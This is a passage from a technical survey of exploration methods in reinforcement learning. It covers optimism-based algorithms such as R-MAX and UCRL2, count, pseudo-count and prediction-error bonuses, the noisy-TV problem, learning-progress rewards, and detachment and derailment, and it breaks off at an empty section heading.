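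*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is the simplest version. The agent's initial model assumes that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. Once the agent has tried a state-action pair a set number of times, it replaces the assumption for that pair with the averages it observed. The agent always follows the best plan in its current model. That plan either is nearly optimal in the real environment or leads to a pair the agent does not yet know well, in which case the agent learns something.

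Strehl and Littman (2008) analysed a gradual alternative called MBIE-EB in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a bonus of β/√N(s,a) to the estimated reward of every state-action pair and solves the resulting model, where N(s,a) is the number of times the pair has been tried and β is a weight. The bonus uses a square root because quadrupling the number of observations halves the typical error of an average. It is therefore a margin for how much better the pair might be than it has looked so far.

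For both algorithms, the guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance ε. It holds with high probability, but it does not say when those steps occur, because the agent may reach some part of the environment very late. In Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, the limit for R-MAX, without constants and logarithms, is

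S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions in each. For the textbook maze, with 47 states, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 6 × 10^14 steps. An agent with planning learns that maze in a few thousand.

Part of the gap arises because the bound also covers environments much harder than the maze. The formula allows for values as high as 1/(1 − γ), or 20, while no value in the maze exceeds 1. A refined bound that accounts for this gives about 7 × 10^10 steps. The factor S² arises because learning a general model means estimating S²A transition probabilities. If each action can lead to only a few states, one factor of S disappears, which leaves about 1.5 billion steps. Strehl and colleagues say that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for practical problems, so the bounds are more useful for comparing how algorithms scale than for predicting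 learning times.

Prior knowledge can also limit exploration, because the refined bound counts only state-action pairs whose optimistic initial value is at least about as high as the state's true value. For example, an agent that knows a ten-step route to a goal on a grid need not search for a shorter one among squares ten or more steps from the start. At most 181 squares are closer than that, however large the grid is. This works only while the goal stays where it is, since an agent that ignored the distant squares would miss a new goal there.

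UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) present in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, applies optimism to the whole model. It considers every model that is statistically compatible with its data and follows the best plan for the most favourable one. It replans only when the number of tries for some pair has doubled, so a pair that it tries a million times triggers about 20 replans. The guarantee limits regret, the total reward that the agent loses over T steps compared with an optimal agent. Without constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

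D S √(A T)

The diameter D is the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. It enters the bound because an exploratory mistake can leave the agent up to D steps from where it should be. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT). In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) proved a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for their variant, UCRL2B, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. This nearly matches the lower bound in environments like mazes, where Γ is small.

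These formulas show how the guaranteed learning time grows when a square maze doubles in width, so that S quadruples and D doubles:

| Algorithm | Source of optimism | Increase in the bound on learning time |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | maximum reward until a pair is well known | 16 times |
| MBIE-EB | count bonus | 16 times |
| UCRL2 | most favourable plausible model | 64 times |
| UCRL2B | the same, with tighter error margins | 8 times |

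The first two figures are for a fixed discount factor, and the last two are for a fixed average loss per step. The eightfold increase for UCRL2B matches both the lower bound and the rough estimate for the delay of a recency bonus. The 16-fold increase for R-MAX is partly a result of how the algorithm was first analysed. Szita and Szepesvári (2010) proved that the experience a slightly modified R-MAX needs grows only in proportion to the number of states.

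Computation is a separate obstacle. R-MAX and MBIE repeatedly solve their entire model, which Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) identified as the reason they are impractical for large problems. Their faster versions make small incremental updates instead, with only slightly weaker guarantees.

The guarantees are also a poor guide to which algorithm works best. Rao and Whiteson (2012) attribute R-MAX's weak practical results to the period before it has enough data on a state, when it assigns all the actions there the same value and chooses among them at random. In *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008), R-MAX and MBIE-EB earned almost the same reward over 5,000 steps in a chain of six states. On a task with six slot machines that pay out at very different rates, MBIE-EB earned more than three times as much as R-MAX.

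Szita and Lőrincz also tested a recency bonus in a fixed maze of 50 by 50 squares, with a large reward in one corner and smaller ones in two others. The agent came within 5% of the optimum in 19 of 20 runs, after about 27,000 steps, while random exploration (ε-greedy with ε = 0.2) never did. But it came within 0.2% in only nine runs, and a bonus based on visit frequency did so in ten. The best method, which gives every state-action pair one imaginary transition to a paradise state and lets real experience dilute it, came within 0.2% in all 20 runs, after about 31,000 steps.

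### When the environment keeps changing

An algorithm designed for a fixed environment can fail to detect change. MBIE uses only a limited number of observations for each state-action pair and ignores later ones, so it would never learn that a familiar passage had closed. An agent in a changing environment has to keep testing, and how much testing is worthwhile depends on how long each discovery stays useful.

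Suppose that the environment changes every C steps on average, and that an agent unaware of the latest change loses a share g of its reward. Testing takes a share f of its time, and a change goes unnoticed for Nm/(2f) steps on average. The total share of reward lost is then about

f + g N m / (2 f C)

The total loss is smallest when f = √(gNm/(2C)). With 188 pairs, two-step detours, a 30% loss and a change every 100,000 steps, the best share of time to spend on tests is 2.4%, and the total loss is 4.7%. With 100 times as many pairs, the share is 24% and the total loss is 47% by the same formula, so the agent would do better to ignore the changes and accept the 30% loss. The calculation assumes that the agent tests all pairs equally often, so an agent with some idea of where changes occur could still benefit from testing.

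Jaksch and colleagues extended UCRL2 to environments that change abruptly a limited number of times. Their agent periodically discards everything it has learned and starts again. If there are ℓ periods without change, it restarts at steps i³/ℓ² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For ten periods in a million steps, this means 464 restarts, with the gaps lengthening to about 6,400 steps. There are far more restarts than changes because the agent does not know when the changes happen. The regret is at most of order

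ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √A

If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, ℓ grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The agent then never catches up completely, and the bound on its loss per step is proportional to the cube root of the rate of change. Halving this per-step bound requires an environment that changes one eighth as often.

An environment that drifts a little on every step has as many periods as steps, so this bound says nothing useful about it. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, measure the amount of change instead. On each step they take the largest change in any pair's expected reward and the largest change in any pair's transition probabilities, and they add these up over time. A door that closes completely adds 2 to the total for transitions, because one outcome loses a probability of 1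 and another gains it. If B is the sum of the two totals, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

D S^(2/3) √A (B T³)^(1/4)

where D is now the largest diameter that the environment has at any time. At a steady rate of drift, halving the guaranteed loss per step requires one sixteenth as much change.

The algorithm estimates the environment from a sliding window of recent steps. Cheung and colleagues showed that just adding such a window to UCRL2 can fail. For example, two rooms may be joined by two passages, exactly one of which is open at any time. If the agent tries each passage while it happens to be closed, its window shows both as closed. The resulting model has no route between the rooms, although one always existed. More generally, the diameter of the estimated environment can grow in proportion to the length of the window, even when the real diameter stays small. Cheung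 and colleagues fix this by widening the range of models the agent considers plausible beyond what the data in the window would justify. The agent then continues to allow for a passage that its recent experience seems to rule out, much as Dyna-Q+ gives an increasing bonus to a wall it has not tested for a long time.

The best window and the best amount of widening depend on how fast the environment changes. Cheung and colleagues tune both with a second learning algorithm, as Sutton suggested for κ, which tries different settings and favours those that earn more reward. They prove that this achieves a bound of the same order without knowing the amount of change in advance. The algorithm does not need to measure change directly, but it can favour a setting only after that setting has led to more reward, and a rare shortcut in a large maze provides little such evidence.

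### Experiments on re-exploration

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) tested a prediction-error bonus in a changing environment too large for tabular methods. The agents moved through Jelly Bean World, an endless grid that the software generates as the agent explores. Green items were worth 1 and red items −1. The experimenters repeatedly reversed these rewards, rotated the agent's view or swapped the colours of the items and the background.

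The experimenters compared two standard learning algorithms without world models. PPO, which adjusts its policy using only fresh experience, coped with many of the reward reversals. DQN, a neural version of Q-learning that trains on stored experience, failed under all of them. It recovered from abrupt reversals a million steps apart when they shrank its store of past experience and restarted its random exploration at each change, but this fix requires knowing when changes will come.

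PPO also failed after the colour swap. Its reward collapsed, then recovered at once when the original colours returned. Steinparz and colleagues then added a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, weighted at 0.85 against 0.15 for the task reward. With the bonus, PPO adapted to the new colours and performed significantly better over five runs. The agent hardly explored when the bonus weight was too low and did nothing but explore when it was too high.

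These changes affected the whole world at once, so the agent met them wherever it was and did not have to go back and check a distant place, which is the time-consuming part of finding a shortcut. The result supports using prediction error to speed up adaptation after the agent has met a change, but it does not show whether such a bonus would lead an agent to a change it has not met. Steinparz and colleagues left model-based agents to future work. DQN's failure suggests a risk for model-based agents that train their world model on a large store of old experience, since much of that store may describe an environment that no longer exists.

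Antonov and Dayan simulated a distant change directly, though in a small maze. The more uncertain their agent was about a distant barrier, the more exploratory value its planning carried back to the start. In another simulation, two barriers closed off a section of corridor that the agent had never entered. The agent planned through this section and valued the second barrier on the assumption that the first had opened. A recency bonus cannot represent this dependence because it tracks the time since each action was last tried separately for each action.

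Antonov and Dayan intended their model partly as an account of replay in the hippocampus, where cells that encode places fire again in sequence while an animal rests. *The hippocampus as an epistemic forager* (2025) also proposes that curiosity and reward together steer both exploration and replay, to explain why replay in foraging rodents favours decision points as well as reward sites. If this is right, animals avoid having to check everything by replaying the few places where new information could change what they do.

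## Measuring novelty when states do not repeat

Count bonuses and recency bonuses depend on recognising a state-action pair when it recurs. If no state ever recurs, no count rises above one and the time since the agent last tried an action in its current state is undefined, so neither bonus can favour one state over another.

In a large environment, most visit counts are still zero when training ends, as Sasikumar (2017) notes in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*. An unvisited state gets the full bonus even if it closely resembles a state the agent has visited a thousand times.

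A single irrelevant number that keeps changing can make every state unique. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, every observation includes a step counter, so no observation recurs within an episode. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested NovelD, a bonus that rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode, on a MiniHack task with several rooms and on another called Freeze. NovelD failed on both. Counting the agent's positions instead solved the task with several rooms but not Freeze, while counting the game's text messages solved Freeze but not the task with several rooms. A designer can therefore make counts useful again by choosing which details to ignore, but the right choice differs between tasks.

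### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the table with a density model, which gives every possible observation a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on x once more. In a table of frequencies, ρ would be N/n, where N is the number of times x has occurred in n observations, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Treating N and n as unknowns and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

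N̂(x) = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The denominator measures how much observing x once more changes the model. A familiar observation changes it very little, so its pseudo-count is high.

Suppose a robot observes its place in a room and whether a flickering lamp is on. Its density model estimates the probability of an observation by multiplying the frequencies of these two features. In 100 observations, the robot has been at the desk 20 times and at the window once, always with the lamp off. The lamp was on in 50 observations made elsewhere. The robot now sees the desk with the lamp on for the first time. The probability of this observation is ρ = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 before the model is updated and ρ′ = 21/101 × 51/101 = 0.105 afterwards. The pseudo-count N̂ is therefore 17.9, close to the 20 earlier visits to the desk. For the window with the lamp on, it is 0.99. An exact count would be zero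 for both, but a bonus of 1/√N̂ is 0.24 at the desk and 1.0 at the window.

Two observations count as similar if training the model on one raises the probability it assigns to the other. Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in the video game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, tried to cross for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true count, although the cars were in different positions each time. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the scenes at the start and the far side look partly alike. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts of the two positions also differed from the ratio between their true counts. Pseudo-counts are therefore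 more reliable for ranking states by novelty than for estimating how often each was visited.

The method puts conditions on the density model. Seeing x must never lower its probability, or the pseudo-count turns negative. If the probability doesn't change at all, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus disappears. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network called PixelCNN as the density model, adds that the model's rate of learning has to decay over time. A simple calculation shows why. If each new observation always has the same weight α in the model, the formula reduces to

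N̂(x) = ρ (1 − α) / α

With α = 0.001, an observation that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 10 no matter how long the agent keeps seeing it, so its bonus never fades.

Sasikumar's alternative builds the density model on the features that the agent already uses to estimate values, so the agent needs no separate model of images. A state whose features have appeared often gets a high count. The agent therefore treats two states with the same features as equally novel.

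Pseudo-counts are also linked to information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a suitable mixture of density models, the information gain is at most 1/N̂. A bonus of 1/√N̂ falls more slowly than 1/N̂, so it encourages at least as much exploration as information gain would. They cite Kolter and Ng's result that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal learning, even in tabular problems.

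### Prediction error

An agent with a world model already has another measure of familiarity, namely how far the model's forecast missed. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) describes an early neural version. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared error

b = ‖f(s,a) − φ(s′)‖²

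where φ converts an observation into a list of numbers, its features, and f predicts the features of the next observation. A state the agent has never seen earns almost nothing if the model predicts it correctly from experience with similar ones. Two transitions are the same, for this bonus, if learning one lets the model predict the other.

The choice of φ matters a lot. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, keep all the important information and stay stable during training. None of their four candidates guaranteed all three. Raw pixels keep all the information, but small irrelevant details can dominate the prediction error, and agents that predicted pixels did badly in every environment they tested. A neural network with fixed random weights gives stable features but may discard important information. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, keeps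 most of the information but also some of the noise.

The fourth candidate, inverse-dynamics features, comes from a network trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next. Trees moving outside a robot's window don't help predict the action, so the network isn't trained to represent them. For the same reason, the features may leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect. Autoencoder and inverse-dynamics features also change during training, so the bonus for a transition can change even if the agent has learned nothing new about it.

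### Random network distillation

A bonus can also come from a prediction task that has nothing to do with the environment's dynamics. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a method with two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error:

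b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output serves only to give the predictor something to learn about each observation. The predictor matches that output more closely for observations like those it has trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit rose, so the error could stand in for a count of similar images.

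Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too few similar examples, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks information or is too simple, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of examples is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes the errors caused by randomness and by an inadequate model, because the target's output depends only on the observation and the predictor can have the same structure as the target.

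Because the target's weights never change, it can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. If the images vary too little numerically, its outputs are nearly constant and the error contains little information. The method therefore normalises every input using its running mean and standard deviation. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two remaining drawbacks: the target needs a suitable initialisation, and the bonus fades as the predictor generalises, which can happen before the agent has visited everything. In principle, a predictor could match the target perfectly on every possible image. The digit experiment showed no such excessive generalisation, but it was much smaller than training a game-playing agent.

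### Bonuses that reset each episode

In many tasks, each episode takes place in a new environment, such as a newly generated dungeon or a different house, so experience from earlier episodes gives the agent little information about which corridors it has already searched in this one. An episodic bonus measures novelty only against the current episode and resets when the next one begins. Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic counts from three leading methods for such tasks, and all three failed to learn.

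Their own method, E3B, extends the episodic count to states that don't repeat. It represents each state by inverse-dynamics features φ and computes

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode and records how much experience the agent has in each direction of feature space. The small constant λ keeps C invertible. If every state had its own feature, C would contain the visit counts on its diagonal, and the bonus would be about 1/N for a state visited N times in the episode.

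With two features and λ = 0.1, an agent that has visited the state (1, 0) four times has a matrix C with 4.1 and 0.1 on the diagonal. Another visit earns a bonus of 1/4.1, or 0.24. A slightly different observation, (0.995, 0.1), earns 0.34, and the new direction (0, 1) earns 10. The bonus depends only on the features, so the step counter in MiniHack does no harm if the features leave it out. E3B comes close to counting positions in discrete navigation tasks, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026).

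*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) measures novelty by distance in time instead of by features. An observation is novel if the agent would need many steps to reach it from the ones in its episodic memory. *Never Give Up* (2020) combines two time scales by multiplying an episodic bonus by a lifelong novelty factor. The episodic bonus quickly discourages returning to a state within an episode, and the lifelong factor slowly discourages states that the agent has visited in many episodes.

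| Bonus | Observations count as the same if | When a familiar state earns more again |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | seeing one makes the other more probable | never, if the model's learning rate decays properly |
| Forward-prediction error | experience of one helps predict the other | when the model's forecasts there get worse |
| Random network distillation | training on one reduces the error on the other | when the predictor forgets it |
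| E3B | their inverse-dynamics features point the same way | at the start of the next episode |

### Recency without a table

None of these bonuses grows with the time since the agent last tried an action in a given state, as the Dyna-Q+ bonus does. Resetting every episode restores all the bonuses at once, however long the agent has been away from each place. Prediction error rises after the environment changes, but only once the agent has encountered the change.

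A novelty measure that gradually discounts old observations comes closer. The pseudo-count with a fixed weight α does this, although it is a fault when the environment does not change. Each step without x multiplies the probability of x by 1 − α. With α = 0.001, a pseudo-count of 10 falls to 3.7 after 1,000 steps without x and to 0.07 after 5,000, so the bonus rises again. Unlike the √τ bonus, it also rises for observations that resemble x.

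*A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* demonstrated the effect in a small experiment with a neural network. A robot trained in one environment until the network detected nothing novel there, and then trained in another. When the robot returned, the network again detected as novel the features that the second environment lacked, such as a crack in the wall. The network only detected novelty and did not turn it into a reward for going back.

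Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, show that an agent in a changing environment has to limit the influence of old data to keep its uncertainty estimates accurate. An optimistic agent that discards old data becomes uncertain again about places it has not visited recently, so it has a reason to return. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) applies forgetting to the value estimates rather than to the data.

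*Venture* (2026), a method for training robots, gives a bonus only for the amount by which a state's novelty exceeds a running average of recent novelty. The bonus continues after the robot has solved its task, partly because a real robot's surroundings keep changing. *Venture* sets the weight so that the novelty in an average episode would add 10% of the reward for one success. After the first round of training, the amount stayed between 4% and 9%. This keeps some exploration going indefinitely, but the bonus depends on how unusual a place is, not on whether it has gone unchecked.

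### The noisy-TV problem

If an outcome is random, no amount of experience makes it predictable. The best forecast for a fair coin that shows 0 or 1 is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. A count bonus of 1/√N falls to 0.01 after 10,000 flips, but the prediction error remains 0.5. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore prefer flipping the coin to exploring places it could learn about.

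The usual illustration is a television that shows random images. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested its effect in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. Without the television, an agent rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television and an action that changed its channel at random slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

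Inverse-dynamics features did not prevent the problem. They can filter out a tree moving in the wind, but here the agent's own action changed the picture, so the picture helped to identify the action. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* reports that a curious agent similarly kept firing because each shot changed what it saw. The paper's bonus avoided this because the view after a shot is only one step from the view before it.

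Burda and colleagues note that a predictable event can also look like noise when the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or information is missing. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the general problem to bonuses that mix epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, with irreducible randomness.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several bonuses in a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The cells in the right half show 200 new random pixels on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time, while its world model learns to predict the pixels from the cell's row and column. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's error in the left half, where perfect prediction is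 possible. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

| Reward for exploring | Final error in the learnable half | Share of late steps in the noisy half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 57% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | nearly 100% |
| Count bonus | 5.59 | 41% |
| Random network distillation, from position | 2.22 | 47% |
| Random network distillation, from pixels | 6.84 | 99% |

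The figures are averages over five runs. By step 15,000, the prediction-error agent had settled permanently in the noisy cells, and its world model ended up no better than an untrained one. Random network distillation did almost as badly when it worked from pixels. Its prediction target is not random, but every visit to a noisy cell still produces an image that the predictor has never seen. When the method received only the row and column, its bonus behaved like a visit count, and it did slightly better than random actions.

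The high error with the exact count bonus is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, since counting ignores whether a cell is learnable. But the count agent spent less time there than the random agent, whose model was far more accurate. The cause may be which cells the count agent visited and in what order, because the model trained on each observation only once, as it arrived. Random action also had an unusual advantage in this grid. Wandering covered the learnable half well, because it was next to the start and had no walls.

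### Rewarding learning progress

The main reply to the noisy television is to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. If e is the error on a transition before the model trains on it and e′ the error afterwards, the reward is

b = e − e′

A reward for improvement in the model's predictions should disappear once the model has learned all it can about a coin toss, because its predictions should then stop improving. The reward should also disappear for transitions the model already predicts perfectly, leaving only the transitions it is currently learning.

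Measuring the improvement is difficult. Suppose the forecast for the coin is 0.5 and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. If the coin shows 1, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, an apparent progress of 0.05, although the agent has learned nothing about the next flip. Under this rule, progress measured on the outcome used for the update is always a tenth of the error, so the reward still draws the agent to noise as it did before.

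Testing the model on a fresh outcome avoids this bias but makes the measurement noisier. If outcomes vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two absolute errors has a standard deviation of about 0.85, even when the model has stopped improving. The agent would need roughly 29,000 such comparisons to measure an average improvement of 0.01 to within 0.005. The model would usually have stopped improving by then. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but measures past rather than current progress.

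In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the one-step progress reward used the same outcome before and after the update. Its final error was 2.94, much better than with the prediction-error reward but worse than with random actions. The agent still spent 68% of its late steps in the noisy half.

Curiosity-Critic tries to remedy this by estimating how much of the world model's error is permanent. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the error that remains after each update. The reward is the world model's current error minus the critic's estimate, so it approaches zero both for noise and for transitions the model has learned. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it predicts only the size of the error, not the pixels. It also pools evidence from many cells instead of relying on one outcome. By step 400, its estimate for noisy cells was within 5% of the true value.

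The final error was 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent that was given the true noise level in advance. The model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the best bonus without a critic and 34,400 for one-step progress. The agent spent 29% of its late steps in the noisy half.

If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the extra data correct the estimate. If the critic overestimates the noise, the reward falls to zero and the agent has no incentive to return and collect the data that would correct the error, so it may neglect something it could have learned. In the experiment, 30% of the actions were random, which brought the agent back to such cells anyway. Random actions would be less likely to do so in a large environment with long routes.

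Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* and found that the learner's own update rule matters as much as the reward. Their agent repeatedly chose which of several numbers to observe, and a separate learner predicted each one. In one test, two of the numbers were pure noise around a fixed mean, one drifted slowly and one was constant. The best strategy is to concentrate on the drifting number, because it is the only one that the agent can always learn more about.

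One simple reward is how much each observation changes the learner's estimate. With a fixed step size, noisy numbers keep changing the estimates, so they continue to produce reward. Linke and colleagues therefore used learners that adjust their own step sizes. If a learner's errors keep switching between too high and too low, it reduces its step size, and the reward for noise fades. If the errors mostly have the same sign, as they do for a drifting number, the step size stays large. With these learners, rewarding changes in the estimate worked reliably across their tests. Rewards that required the error to fall sometimes did worse, because the error on a drifting number may not fall even when the learner tracks it well.

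### When perfect optimisation skips the informative action

A better reinforcement learning algorithm would not necessarily solve these problems. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, calculated what an agent would do if it maximised an intrinsic reward exactly. In their example, a machine's alarm will either sound a single time, after a delay the agent doesn't know, or stay silent forever. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes:

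- In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off.
- In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display stays on. From then on, the button that the agent presses sets the digit on the display, and only the colour is random.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Viteri and colleagues compare the two modes by asking whether the record from one could replace the record from the other. Inspection is strictly more informative, because an agent that inspected can simulate the display it missed from the probabilities it already knows. If the agent played instead, it cannot reconstruct the answer, since the alarm might still ring after any finite silence. If an agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in reproducing the answer is (1 − s)/2.

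The count bonus nevertheless rewards play more than inspection. The environment has four observations, labelled 0 to 3, and the bonus for each is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier occurrences. After inspection, the agent sees almost only zeros and earns a total bonus of about 63 over 1,000 steps. In play mode, it can earn about 111 by alternating between the two display buttons, which spreads the observations over all four labels. The researchers proved that for any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

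A reward for surprising observations fails for every discount factor below 1 because the display's colours never become predictable. Empowerment instead fails because it measures control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as the greatest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about the next state. A working display gives the agent one bit of control each time it responds, while a dark one gives none. Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for empowerment may stay in a small area with many states to switch between.

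More planning or computation only makes these agents skip inspection more reliably. An agent that picked its first action at random from the three buttons would inspect a third of the time and have an error of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the exact maximisers. The example is deliberately harsh, because the first action cannot be undone. In a maze where the agent could inspect later, skipping the informative action would usually only delay the discovery.

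Information gain passes the alarm test as long as later rewards are discounted. Each policy eventually gains an average of 2 bits about the alarm, but inspecting provides one of them immediately, so discounting favours it. If all rewards count equally over an infinite time, the totals are the same and the agent has no reason to inspect. The Brier gain, a related reward that measures squared changes in the agent's beliefs, gives the same results.

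Other measures of belief change can fail in other cases. Suppose one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one by one and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, learning all four bits together earns 1.875, while learning three bits separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total. This reward passes the alarm test but is higher for the less informative action. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second.

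Viteri and colleagues proved that total information gain and total Brier gain reward every strict improvement in exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability. They also constructed a score that does so for any set of worlds. It adds up the errors in reproducing what other policies would have observed, but no single algorithm can compute it for every policy.

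In a study of 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version of the score produced more informative three-step policies than the Brier gain in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the Brier gain. Even the objectives that pass require a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. An agent that learns from camera images has no such list, so it must approximate information gain, for example by training several world models and measuring how much they disagree.

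## Detachment: abandoning a promising frontier

A bonus can rank states correctly by novelty and still fail because the agent stops returning to the states that lead to novel ones. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, call this detachment and define it as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". An area is interesting if evidence, such as a low visit count, suggests that it could lead to undiscovered parts of the environment. These areas lie at the frontier, the set of visited states from which some action leads to an unvisited state.

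### Two mazes and one starting point

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. An agent starts every episode between a west maze and an east maze. It enters the west maze first, and novelty bonuses lead it about halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where every square is new, so it learns to go east and explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze remains unexplored, but the squares leading there earn almost no bonus because the agent has visited them many times.

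The agent could still cross those squares if it remembered what lay beyond them. But its neural network has since trained only on experience from the east, and networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting). Detachment requires the loss of both the bonuses and the memory of the route. If only the memory were lost, the bonuses would guide the agent through the west maze again as they did the first time.

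*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant in which the agent reaches the frontier repeatedly but uses up the bonus there before it takes the action that leads onward. Suppose a frontier state has four actions and only one leads onward. The agent takes that action only when it chooses at random, which it does 10% of the time. Each visit then has a 2.5% chance of success, so the agent needs 40 visits on average, by which time a count bonus of 1/√N for the state has fallen from 1 to 0.16. If the agent must take three such actions in a row, and nothing visible changes until the third, it needs about 64,000 attempts and the bonus falls to 0.004.

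Attaching the bonus to state-action pairs helps when a single action in a state remains untried. That action keeps its full bonus however often the agent visits the state, provided that the agent can plan with actions it has never taken, as Dyna-Q+ does. Random network distillation lacks this protection because it computes its bonus from the observation alone.

### Derailment

An agent can also fail to return to a frontier it is still trying to reach, which Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. Agents with exploration bonuses usually rely on random actions to discover new states and on the bonuses to lead them back to those states. But the agent keeps taking random actions on the way back, and these may throw it off course.

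If each step has a 5% chance of a random action that ruins the attempt, the agent completes a 20-step route 36% of the time and a 100-step route 0.6% of the time. Lowering the chance to 1% raises success on the longer route to 37%, but the agent then explores very little once it arrives. If the randomness is gradually reduced during training, the agent can reach distant states reliably only after it has almost stopped exploring.

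A derailed agent needs to suspend its random actions until it reaches the frontier, whereas a detached agent needs a record of where the frontier was. The two failures can be hard to tell apart. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) treats them as a single problem and reports that an agent with a bonus struggled to revisit a promising state, which either failure could cause.

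The best evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. In their 2020 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues trained an agent for a billion frames with a count bonus, and it never succeeded. In all 20 runs, the agent discovered how to close both grippers on the object, but in 18 of them it did this at most a tenth as often as it touched the object with one gripper, even though the grasp had one of the highest bonuses. The agent evidently had trouble repeating the grasp, but the counts do not show whether random actions spoiled its attempts or it was slow to learn a difficult skill.

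### Whether a world model prevents detachment

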